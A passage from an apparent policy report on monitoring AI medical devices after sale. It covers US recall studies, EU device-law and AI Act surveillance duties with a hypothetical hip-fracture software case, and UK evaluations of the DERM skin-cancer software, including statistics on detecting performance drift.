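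When a model's performance drifts slowly, there may be no particular day when it failed. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) cites a prediction model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over time as its false alarms increased. Researchers discovered this by tracking its performance. Nurses who work with such a model may start ignoring it, and Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who ignore an unhelpful tool rarely think to report it as broken. The hospital's data staff could detect the decline from patients' outcomes, but again they would have no duty to tell the FDA. The manufacturer might notice that the inputs had changed and fix the problem in a routine update, and the fault might then never appear in either database.

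### Recalls

A recall shows at least that a manufacturer or the FDA thought a problem needed correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked 950 cleared AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, letter in JAMA Health Forum, 2025). They found 182 recalls, affecting 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent). They counted a recall once for each device it covered, so one fault shared by several products could count several times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. At the end of the study, 108 recalls remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

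Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43 per cent) came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all devices cleared through 510(k). The 43 per cent is a share of recalls, and 96.6 per cent of AI devices had no recall in their first year. The higher share of early recalls may come partly from the age of the products, because newer devices can contribute only early recalls. A device cleared in 2023, for example, could not have had a recall in its fourth year by November 2024.

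Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Another possible explanation is that hospitals use these companies' products far more, which would give faults more chances to appear. The analysis did not adjust for use.

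A spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the numbers, although the researchers had taken them from the FDA's public records.

A newer analysis suggests a weaker link between recalls and missing validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, half of them within 458 days.

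| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference is almost threefold, but after adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimate that devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study. The 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value under their model, runs from 0.84 to 3.52. It therefore includes 1, which would mean no difference in risk. They still describe missing information as one of the most significant factors, because they required only an 80 per cent probability that it raised the risk.

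Recall risk was most clearly associated with hardware. Products that combined software with a physical device had about 4.5 times the recall risk of software sold alone (interval 1.9 to 10.7). Many of these recalls may have had little to do with AI. The recalls listed in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* include one for low battery life, one for a probe handle that could crack, and two for grease that left marks on head scans. The study attributes 75 per cent of its 113 recalls to software, but some of those were for ordinary faults, such as failing to start up on time. A clinical study of the algorithm's accuracy might not have caught any of these problems.

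Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found matches for only 77 of the 903 devices. Reports are a useful warning when they exist, since half of the 16 devices found in both sources were recalled, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. The most common problem recorded for recalled devices concerned how people used them.

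### Better reports

Some remedies would keep the present system and improve the data it collects. Ong and colleagues want standard codes that identify AI devices, and identifiers that connect each version's clearance, adverse event reports and recalls. Researchers would then have much less matching to do by hand. Regulators, already short of money and staff, would have to pay for new databases and agree on what counts as AI. Ong and colleagues warn that when manufacturers decide this themselves, marketing may influence their decision.

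Babic and colleagues would also have manufacturers report every quarter on significant changes to the training data or to where and how hospitals use the device. The reports would cover how well the device performs in different groups and whether similar patients get similar results. These reports could expose the skin-cancer fault even if no one complained.

It would also add work for manufacturers whose products have nothing wrong with them. Babic and colleagues admit it is unclear which changes would count as significant, and a manufacturer cannot report a change in a hospital's patients that it does not know about. Extra fields are useless if people leave them blank, as they did with the location field in all 943 reports.

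They also suggest that an independent investigator examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. This would prevent some wrong classifications, but it could delay warnings that other hospitals need. It would be safer to file the report on time and correct it after the investigation.

A cheaper proposal is a label, like the nutrition label on food, that describes the patients on whom the manufacturer trained and tested the device. A hospital in California could see that a product had been tested only on middle-aged white men in New York. The label would warn of a possible problem, but someone would still have to check whether the device worked on the hospital's own patients.

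### Active monitoring

Active monitoring means measuring performance on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. The American College of Radiology has started a registry, ASSESS-AI, to collect data on how AI products perform in use. Sebin and Sebin propose that hospitals count harms and near misses per use and decide in advance what result would make them restrict or withdraw a system.

At 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers examined 1,469 consultations in which a language model had advised staff. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8 per cent, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. In 118 other cases, the advice fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed. Adverse event reports alone could not have provided this information, because they count neither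 uses nor benefits.

The obvious objection is cost, because someone has to review cases, follow up patients and send in the data. Ong and colleagues doubt that hospitals with weak computer systems can manage this. The FDA would also need experts to interpret the results. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the agency's main review units were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. The health department says it is still recruiting such experts.

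Regulators could save money by watching the riskiest products most closely. *PROACTIVE-AI* describes a tool that scores each device's risk of recall at the time of clearance, using data that Lee and colleagues collected. The number of patients in a device's clinical trials influenced the score most. But the tool could direct attention to the wrong products, because a device can be recalled for a fault such as a cracked handle and a biased algorithm may never be recalled.

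Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming evidence. This would give companies a strong reason to finish their studies, but a hospital could lose a device it depends on because the manufacturer missed a deadline. Sebin and Sebin favour closer oversight but concede that there is still little evidence that it prevents harm.

### Algorithmovigilance

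Drug regulators have long experience of looking for harm after sale, because trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. The work is called pharmacovigilance, and in 2021 a researcher named Embi proposed "algorithmovigilance" for the equivalent work on health care algorithms. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, set out what AI could borrow:

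- reports from anyone affected, including patients, with details of the software version, the equipment and the events leading up to the error
- a shared vocabulary, so that hospitals describe the same fault in the same way
- periodic safety reports after approval, with results from different hospitals and periods
- tests of whether the product caused the harm
- published lists of known problems for staff and patients

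To test whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors may stop it and see whether the reaction goes away, or give it again and see whether the reaction returns. Investigators can test software in a similar way by running the same case again, then changing one component at a time to find the cause. In this respect, AI is easier to investigate than a drug, because rerunning an old scan doesn't put a patient at risk. But this method works only if the hospital has kept the original scan and the manufacturer can still run the version of the software that read it.

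The comparison with drugs is weaker in other respects. A tablet is the same in every hospital, but AI software can perform differently depending on the scanner, the staff and the latest update, so reports about one product may describe several different problems. Drug labels also state how common each side effect is, for example whether it affects at least one patient in 100, and a similar label for AI would need the usage figures that MAUDE lacks. Allowing more people to report would bring in more duplicate and mistaken reports to sort through, and would still miss harm that nobody connects with the software.

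The periodic safety report is probably the most useful of these ideas, because the manufacturer has to look for problems even if nobody has complained. Hospitals would need to share outcomes, but the periodic report could reveal drift or unequal performance that individual reports miss.

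## European Union: surveillance duties under device law and the AI Act

The European Union already requires periodic safety reports, which researchers want to borrow from drug regulation, for most AI medical devices. Its device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, also requires every manufacturer to plan how it will look for problems after sale. The FDA only recommends such a plan for AI devices, in draft guidance. The AI Act will add duties for manufacturers and hospitals, but for medical devices the main ones do not start until August 2028.

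### CE marking and notified bodies

Before using the CE marking to declare that a device meets the law, the manufacturer must compile technical documentation, including a risk analysis and clinical evidence that the device achieves its intended purpose. For most devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, nobody outside the company checks this work before sale. For classes IIa, IIb and III, the manufacturer must apply to a notified body, often a private company, which a national authority has designated to assess products.

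Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must therefore assess nearly all AI that reads scans. Europe has no route like 510(k) clearance, but a manufacturer may use another device's clinical data if it shows that the two devices are equivalent.

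The notified body continues to oversee the manufacturer after a device goes on sale. Its certificate lasts at most five years. It audits the manufacturer at least once a year and makes at least one unannounced visit every five years. Changes that could affect the device's safety or performance need its approval, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, so the body has a commercial reason to keep its client happy.

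### What manufacturers must do after sale

Articles 83 and 84 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* require manufacturers to have a surveillance system and a written plan for it. They must actively collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its use, not just wait for complaints. The plan must include indicators and thresholds for reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The regulation does not specify which indicators suit AI software, so a manufacturer could track crashes and processing times but not sensitivity, unless its notified body objected.

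The plan must also provide for clinical follow-up or justify omitting it. Clinical follow-up is the part of device law closest to what engineers call validation. The manufacturer gathers data on how the device performs in patients, for example from a register or a new study. The aims include finding systematic misuse, such as staff using software meant for adults on children's scans, and checking that the intended purpose is still correct.

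Manufacturers of class IIb and III devices must update their periodic safety report at least once a year, and manufacturers of class IIa devices at least every two years. For class I devices, a simpler report is enough, updated when necessary. The periodic report gives the findings of clinical follow-up, the manufacturer's conclusion about benefits and risks, the volume of sales, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. MAUDE lacks such usage figures. But outside researchers rarely benefit from the European reports, because for most AI devices they go only to the notified body and, on request, to the authorities.

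Manufacturers must also report serious incidents, much as they must report adverse events in the United States. Article 87 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* requires a report as soon as the manufacturer establishes that its device caused, or may reasonably have caused, the incident. It also sets deadlines that run from the day the manufacturer learns of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
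| Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

American manufacturers usually have 30 days to report an incident. In Europe, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, and it may send an incomplete report first. Near misses must also be reported. The regulation tells member states to encourage health workers and patients to report suspected incidents but does not require them to report, though some national laws do.

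Less serious problems fall under trend reporting, in Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if it is large enough to threaten the balance of benefits and risks. They measure the rise against the level they predicted in their own documentation. Trend reporting can reveal AI faults that single reports miss. But manufacturers set the expected level, the statistical method and the observation period, so one that predicts many errors at the start may never have a trend to report.

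Under the regulation, a field safety corrective action is a step a manufacturer takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident, such as a software update, a warning or a withdrawal. The manufacturer must tell the authorities beforehand unless the matter is too urgent, and must send users a field safety notice explaining what to do. After any serious incident, the manufacturer must investigate the cause, and the national authority makes its own assessment. Articles 90 and 92 provide for a shared European database, in which the Commission and national authorities are to look for patterns that a single country might miss.

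### One device over two years

In January 2027, a hypothetical company starts selling software that marks suspected hip fractures on X-rays for doctors in emergency departments. The software is in class IIb because a missed fracture can lead to serious harm. It had a sensitivity of 94 per cent in the tests its notified body reviewed.

The company's surveillance plan relies on five partner hospitals, which agree to send confirmed diagnoses every three months. The company will investigate if sensitivity falls below 90 per cent at any of them. It also expects false alarms to lead to two complaints about unnecessary CT scans for every 1,000 X-rays.

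In May 2027, the software and a doctor both miss a fracture. The patient goes home and walks on it, the bone shifts, and she needs a hip replacement instead of a few screws. The hospital tells the company on 3 May. The company had anticipated this kind of harm in its risk analysis, so it has 15 days to report, until 18 May. If the patient had died, the deadline would have been 13 May. The company must report even if it doubts that it needs to because it regards an occasional miss as normal.

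In early 2028, the first periodic safety report covers 60,000 X-rays at 20 hospitals. In the follow-up data, the software found 940 of 1,000 confirmed fractures, which matches the certified rate. The company concludes that the benefits still outweigh the risks and makes the report available to its notified body.

From April to June 2028, the hospitals process 15,000 X-rays, so the company expects about 30 complaints about unnecessary scans. It receives 48. By chance alone, a count that high would occur in fewer than one in 500 such quarters. The company could still argue that it does not have to file a trend report because a few extra scans do not upset the balance of benefits and risks. It looks for the cause anyway and finds that most complaints come from a partner hospital with new X-ray machines. The hospital's diagnoses show that the software found only 81 of the last 100 fractures there.

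In July 2028, the company files a serious incident report because misses at this rate might seriously harm someone. It also tells the authorities that it plans a corrective action, then sends every customer a notice not to use the software with the new machines.

**September 2028.** The notified body approves a retrained version that works with the new machines, and the company releases it.

The surveillance worked because a partner hospital was sending diagnoses. Had the new machines been at one of the other 15 hospitals, the company would have seen the false alarms but might not have discovered the missed fractures, which hurt patients more. The EU device regulation requires the manufacturer to collect data but gives it no right to demand patients' outcomes from a hospital.

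The company also did not have to find out whether patients knew that software had read their X-rays. It had to check whether doctors had stopped examining X-rays that the software left unmarked only if its plan covered this.

### What the AI Act adds, and for whom

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, which includes nearly all diagnostic AI but excludes most class I software. Software that a hospital makes for its own use under an exemption in device law also seems to be excluded, because it doesn't need this assessment.

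A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include deciding who gets public benefits, sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. Amsterdam's welfare model and Copenhagen's emergency-call software, which had no CE marking when ethicists reviewed it, would probably both be covered by this list. Systems with listed uses carry different duties from ordinary medical devices.

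| AI Act article | High-risk medical device | Use listed in Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| 72: monitoring after sale | Manufacturer, which may build it into its existing surveillance | Manufacturer |
| 73: serious incident reports | Manufacturer, but only for breaches of fundamental-rights law | Manufacturer, for every kind of serious incident, with some exceptions |
| 26: duties of deployers | Hospital, but with no duty to tell patients about the AI | Deployer, which must also tell the people affected when the AI makes or assists decisions about them |
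| 27: fundamental-rights impact assessment | Does not apply | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers |

A medical device can also have a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk. For example, software that ranks emergency department patients by urgency may need certification by a notified body and also count as emergency triage. A public hospital using it would then have to carry out the impact assessment as well.

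Article 72 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, much as device law already does. But the manufacturer must also use the data to check that the system still meets all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include examining training data for bias, keeping logs, and designing the system so that a person can oversee it. In the hip-fracture example, the manufacturer would have to check whether doctors can realistically question the software's marks, even if its sensitivity held steady.

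The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Because device law already covers harm to health, Article 73 requires medical device manufacturers to report only the breaches of fundamental rights law, normally within 15 days. The authority that receives the report must pass it on to the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body.

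Suppose the hip-fracture software finds 94 per cent of fractures in white patients and 84 per cent in Black patients. Its overall sensitivity could stay above 90 per cent, so the surveillance plan would not trigger an investigation. The AI Act gives the company a reason to look at the gap, but whether it must report the gap is a difficult legal question, because EU law prohibits racial discrimination in health care but can allow a practice that disadvantages one group if it is objectively justified. The company would have to decide within days whether its own product had broken discrimination law, and few companies are likely to conclude that it had without outside pressure.

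Under Article 26 of the AI Act, hospitals must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's intended purpose. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the manufacturer about serious incidents immediately. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must also inform the authorities and stop using it. These duties may be the Act's most useful addition to surveillance, because device law places few duties on hospitals. But hospitals monitor according to the manufacturer's instructions, so if those do not require data on patients' outcomes, a hospital can comply without ever checking the patients the software did not flag.

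Article 27 of the AI Act requires the deployer of a listed system to describe, before first use, how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The deployer must send the results of this assessment to the authorities and update it when the facts change. This resembles the set-up of an ethical review, but the deployer need not consult the people affected or show that the system is useful. Amsterdam assessed its model's effects on human rights before the pilot, but this did not prevent the failure.

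### The position in December 2026

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules were due to start in stages over three years. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed high-risk uses would have started.

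| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus does not make clear which date applies to a medical device that also has a listed use.

The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 26 and 27. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But both concern only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines such systems is in the delayed chapter. So their duties to monitor and to report incidents do not seem to bind any device manufacturer yet. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2025.

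Hospitals and manufacturers must already support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty the omnibus softened. They also have a clearer legal basis for looking for bias. Since July, deployers as well as developers may use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to detect and correct serious bias if no other data will do. The omnibus states that this permission does not create a duty to check for bias. Those who use the data must protect it, delete it afterwards and not share it, though a hospital that found a gap between white and Black patients could presumably still send the manufacturer the totals.

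Manufacturers have some guidance on combining the two laws. In June 2025 a group of national device regulators and the AI Board, which represents member states, published joint answers to common questions. They explained that a manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation and build the AI Act's monitoring into its existing surveillance. The omnibus obliges the Commission to go further in 2027:

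- by 1 August, guidelines on meeting both laws without duplicated work
- by 2 August, binding rules on which AI Act requirements manufacturers may skip because device law protects people at least as well
- by 2 September, guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template

The rules due on 2 August can relax only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act, so the Commission cannot use those rules to remove the articles on hospitals' duties, monitoring or incident reports.

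### Systems already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems from the Act's requirements for such systems if they were on the market or in use before those requirements' start date. The exemption lasts until a system's design changes significantly, and it covers the hospitals that use the system as well as its manufacturer.

The exemption for AI systems already on the market applies to a type and model rather than to individual units. According to the omnibus, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit before the start date can keep selling the same design afterwards without new certification. A hospital could therefore buy such a product in 2032 and have no duties under Article 26 of the AI Act.

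The company in the example first sold its hip-fracture software in January 2027, so the Act would not apply to the software on 2 August 2028. The retrained version of September 2028 might end the exemption if it counts as a significant change. Under the Act, this is roughly a change that the manufacturer had not planned at the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. Extending the software to children would probably qualify. Whether retraining it for a new X-ray machine would qualify is less clear, and the company would have a financial interest in calling that change minor.

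The exemption could therefore discourage improvements, because a company that fixes a mediocre model may then have to meet the whole AI Act. Drift makes this worse, since it can lower a model's performance without changing the design, which leaves the exemption in place. The oldest systems, which the Act exempts, are also among the most likely to have drifted.

High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their manufacturers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed. This should cover a city's welfare model or a regional emergency service, but it is less clear whether it covers a scan-reading product sold to both public and private hospitals.

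Someone reviewing an exempt system in 2029 may find that the hospital has kept no logs and put nobody in charge of oversight, without breaking the AI Act. The reviewer can still use the evidence from device law, including the surveillance plan and periodic safety reports, if the manufacturer or the authorities will share it. Data protection law also still applies. But any wider ethical review will depend on the owner's willingness, as it did in Copenhagen.

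### Ethics or duplication

Supporters of applying the AI Act to medical devices argue that device law was not written for harms such as discrimination. The preamble to the omnibus likewise states that the Act deals with risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and so complements product law without duplicating it. On this argument, a manufacturer required to look for breaches of rights will find problems that a search for injuries would miss, and an equality body will learn about them too.

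Critics reply that manufacturers already have to manage risks, test performance, run a quality system and monitor their products after sale. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns in *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* that complying with two laws would make regulation more complex and delay products. Speakers at a conference in Barcelona also wanted a simpler framework for AI in health care, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems in general. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only given itself more time.

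The complaint that the AI Act duplicates device law is fairly strong for the work before sale, where both laws require risk management, technical documentation and a quality system. It is weaker for surveillance, because a manufacturer can use one monitoring system for both laws and reports an injury only under device law. Most of the AI Act's remaining surveillance duties, especially those of hospitals, are not in device law.

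But the Act requires only part of an ethical review. The manufacturer must analyse foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and examine its data for bias. For an ordinary medical device, though, the Act does not require the hospital to assess how its own use might affect patients' rights, or to tell patients about the AI. Nobody has to ask whether the hospital needs the device. The Copenhagen reviewers' doubts about usefulness and consent would have no obvious place in a surveillance file that met both laws. The Act does provide a legal reason to measure unequal performance and a public body to report it to, which American device law lacks.

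### The reform of device law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December, would amend the laws on medical devices and laboratory tests and remove devices from most of the AI Act. The European Parliament (2025) summarises the proposal's purpose as reducing the regulatory burden on manufacturers.

The AI Act's Annex I lists product laws in two sections. Device law is in Section A, so the Act's high-risk rules apply to devices directly. The Commission proposed moving device law to Section B, where only a handful of the Act's articles apply, not including Articles 26, 27, 72 and 73. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to a device only if the Commission adopted a further legal act. Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, notes that the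 Commission would have to take those requirements into account when adopting such acts.

In May 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament rejected this move in their deal on the omnibus and kept medical devices in Section A. Machinery did move to Section B, but the Commission must write the AI Act's main requirements, including those on monitoring and incident reports, into machinery law by August 2028. The device proposal, as Gleiss Lutz describes it, only asked the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account, so the surveillance duties would have been much less certain to survive.

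The wider reform of the regulations on medical devices (MDR) and laboratory tests (IVDR) is still under negotiation. In its position paper *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe fully supports the aim of simpler rules. It also wants Europe to accept a single international audit of a manufacturer's quality system, which it says would cut costs without compromising safety. The Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

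On 8 December 2026 the Council announced its own position, summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). It would end routine recertification every five years for most devices. Higher-risk devices, such as artificial heart valves, would be reassessed once, after five years. The Council also wants to streamline the rules for devices that use AI. Talks on the final rules can begin once the full Parliament has adopted its position.

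TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. Its members earn money from such checks, so it is hardly neutral, but the warning makes sense for AI. Recertification requires an outsider to re-examine the whole device after years of updates and drift. If it disappears, the yearly audits and periodic safety reports will have to reveal the slow decline of a model that nobody has complained about. They can do so only if the manufacturer measures the right things and hospitals send it the data.

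## United Kingdom: skin-cancer software in use and the rules for monitoring it

In the hip-fracture example, the manufacturer noticed the missed fractures only because a hospital sent it diagnoses. Some National Health Service (NHS) hospitals have a similar arrangement with Skin Analytics, the London company that makes DERM, which assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions. The company has published results from its surveillance, and they show fairly clearly what monitoring can detect and how long it takes. British device law is also changing, partly because regulators doubt that one assessment before sale is enough for AI.

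### DERM at two hospital trusts

A family doctor who suspects skin cancer refers the patient urgently to a specialist, who should see them within about two weeks. These referrals rose from about 159,000 in 2009–10 to 506,000 in 2019–20. Most of the lesions are harmless, so hospitals hope software can clear some patients without using a dermatologist's time.

At a clinic that uses DERM, a photographer or healthcare assistant photographs the lesion with an iPhone and a magnifying lens. DERM reports the most serious diagnosis whose score passes its threshold. It therefore labels a lesion melanoma if the melanoma score passes the threshold, even if the lesion is probably a harmless growth. A patient whose lesions are all labelled benign can be discharged, and everyone else is referred to a hospital dermatologist.

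*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports how the skin-cancer software DERM performed at University Hospitals Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. The two services saw about 14,500 patients, and DERM assessed 10,925 of them. The accuracy figures cover 8,571 lesions with a known outcome, of which 1,150 were cancers, including 249 melanomas.

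Skin Analytics replaced the software in April 2022. It had set the thresholds of both versions to catch at least 95 per cent of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90 per cent of basal cell carcinomas and two kinds of precancerous lesion. The table adds the two hospitals' results together (author's own calculation).

| | Version A, to April 2022 | Version B, from April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
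| Melanomas labelled as melanoma | 165 of 173 (95.4%) | 76 of 76 (100%) |
| All skin cancers labelled as some form of cancer | 871 of 902 (96.6%) | 246 of 248 (99.2%) |
| Cancers and precancerous lesions referred | 1,983 of 2,117 (93.7%) | 895 of 1,018 (87.9%) |
| Benign lesions cleared | 1,561 of 3,227 (48.4%) | 1,609 of 2,209 (72.8%) |

Version B labelled two basal cell carcinomas as precancerous but still referred both. Together, the two versions labelled 16 of 19 rare cancers as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma. Version A labelled the other three benign. Two of those three lay under the skin without changing its surface, and a review panel decided that staff should not have assessed them with DERM.

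The update cleared many more harmless lesions but referred a smaller share of the precancerous ones. Excluding cancers, version A referred about 90 per cent of them and version B, the updated version, referred 84 per cent (author's own calculation). This doesn't contradict the company's claim to have met its targets, because the group includes unusual moles, for which it had stated no target. Missing a precancerous lesion is also usually much less urgent than missing a melanoma. Still, the abstract mentions the gain in specificity but not this loss, and a hospital deciding whether to accept the update would want to know about both.

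DERM was in class I until June 2022, so its manufacturer could declare that it met the law without an outside assessment. It moved to class IIa after an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, examined the company's documents and quality system. Version A was therefore introduced and retired before any outside body certified the product.

### Missing outcomes and a second reader

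DERM assessed at least one lesion for each of the 10,925 patients, and the accuracy figures leave out at least a fifth of all the lesions it assessed. Only about 3 per cent of patients refused to let researchers use their data, so most of the missing lesions were probably still awaiting a diagnosis.

Version B had 68 lesions with known outcomes for every 100 patients assessed, compared with 87 for version A. The share of lesions confirmed as cancer also fell, from 17 per cent for version A to 8 per cent for version B (author's own calculations). Biopsies take time, so the data may not yet include some of the later patients' cancers. Version B's near-perfect sensitivity is therefore less certain than version A's slightly lower figure.

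The study confirmed cancers by biopsy but usually relied on a dermatologist's opinion for benign lesions, because it would be wrong to remove every harmless-looking mole just to check it. If DERM and the dermatologist both mistook a cancer for a harmless mole, the study counted it as a correctly cleared benign lesion. Thomas and colleagues looked for patients who came back with the same lesion and found no missed cancers among those discharged after an assessment by version A or B. That search might have missed patients who went to a different hospital or whose cancer was still growing slowly.

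The second reader, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics, reviewed every case that DERM had marked for discharge and sent 39 per cent of them to the hospital. This review led to the discovery of 12 cancers among the patients whom version A would have discharged. It led to none among those whom version B would have discharged, although the reviewers sent 734 of them to the hospital. These results are the main argument for dropping the second reader. The argument is slightly weakened by an inconsistency in the article, whose discussion gives 1.2 per cent as the share of version A's overturned cases that proved to be cancer, while the counts from both hospitals give 2.1 per cent.

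Results for people with dark skin are more worrying than the article suggests. Of the lesions with a known outcome, 94 came from patients with the two darkest of six skin types, and 88 of these were benign. DERM cleared 39 of the 88, or 44 per cent. At the rate it achieved for other patients' benign lesions, adjusted for software version, it would have cleared about 57 (author's own calculation). Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but staff had not recorded skin type for 44 per cent of all lesions, so these patients may not be typical. The extra referrals are safer than missed cancers, but they may mean more unnecessary visits to a hospital dermatologist for people with dark skin. DERM also can't assess palms, soles or the skin under nails, where people with dark skin are most likely to develop melanoma.

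Skin Analytics, which sells DERM, helped evaluate it. The company collected and held the data, and two of its staff wrote the first draft of the paper. Their co-authors included researchers from a London hospital, the University of Exeter and Stanford. The team disclosed unflattering details such as the 12 cancers and the mistaken use of an unapproved lens. But they also proposed that the second reader could be removed once the software had met its target for at least six months at two or more sites. DERM had just done that, and they concluded that the evidence supported removal. Surveillance law requires manufacturers to evaluate their own products, but somebody else should probably set the standard those products must meet.

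### The 2025 decision by NICE

Newer totals in the same article cover eleven NHS services, where DERM had classified more than 60,000 lesions and doctors had confirmed 5,385 cancers. These totals show wide use, but they add little evidence of DERM's accuracy without the number of cancers it missed.

In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, recommended letting hospitals use DERM for three years while they and the company gathered more evidence. NICE concluded that the software might roughly halve the number of urgent referrals dermatologists have to see, but wanted to know more about how it compares with dermatologists who assess photographs remotely and how it performs on black and brown skin. NICE did not give a competing product, Moleanalyzer Pro, the same recommendation and asked for more research on it first.

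NICE is independent of Skin Analytics, although much of the evidence it assessed came from studies in which the company took part. DERM could already be sold legally, so NICE's recommendation was advice to hospitals on whether to use it, not a licence. NICE expects a yearly update on the evidence and can withdraw its guidance if the work to gather it doesn't happen, but that would not take DERM off the market.

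In the same year, DERM received European certification in class III, the highest-risk class, for use without a doctor's review. Britain had put it in class IIa, two classes lower. The software can send a patient with melanoma home, so the European class seems to describe the risk more accurately.

### How many cancers it takes to notice a fall

Suppose DERM's true sensitivity is 95 per cent and then drops to 90 per cent, perhaps because clinics have bought new phones. The number of confirmed cancers needed to notice the drop is approximately

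n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

The figure 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 per cent if nothing has changed (a one-sided test), and 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. The denominator is the size of the drop, and because the whole expression is squared, detecting a drop half as large would take roughly four times as many cancers.

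With 150 cancers, the software should miss 7 or 8 at the old sensitivity and 15 at the new one. A monitoring team could raise the alarm at 13 misses. Because misses come in whole numbers, this rule gives a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time and detects the drop about 75 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the formula predicts (author's own calculation). Running the test every month would make false alarms more common, so the team would need a stricter rule.

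If 5 per cent of lesions are cancerous, reaching 150 cancers requires 3,000 lesions. At the 2023 study's rate of 13 per cent, it would require about 1,100. Reaching 150 melanomas at the study's melanoma rate would require about 5,200.

A drop that affects only one group of patients takes far longer to find. The table assumes that each service assesses 500 lesions a month.

| Patients monitored | Total lesions needed | One service | Ten services sharing data |
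|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 5% of lesions cancerous | 3,000 | 6 months | Under 3 weeks |
| A group making up a tenth of patients, 5% cancerous | 30,000 | 5 years | 6 months |
| A group making up a tenth of patients, 1% cancerous | 150,000 | 25 years | 2½ years |

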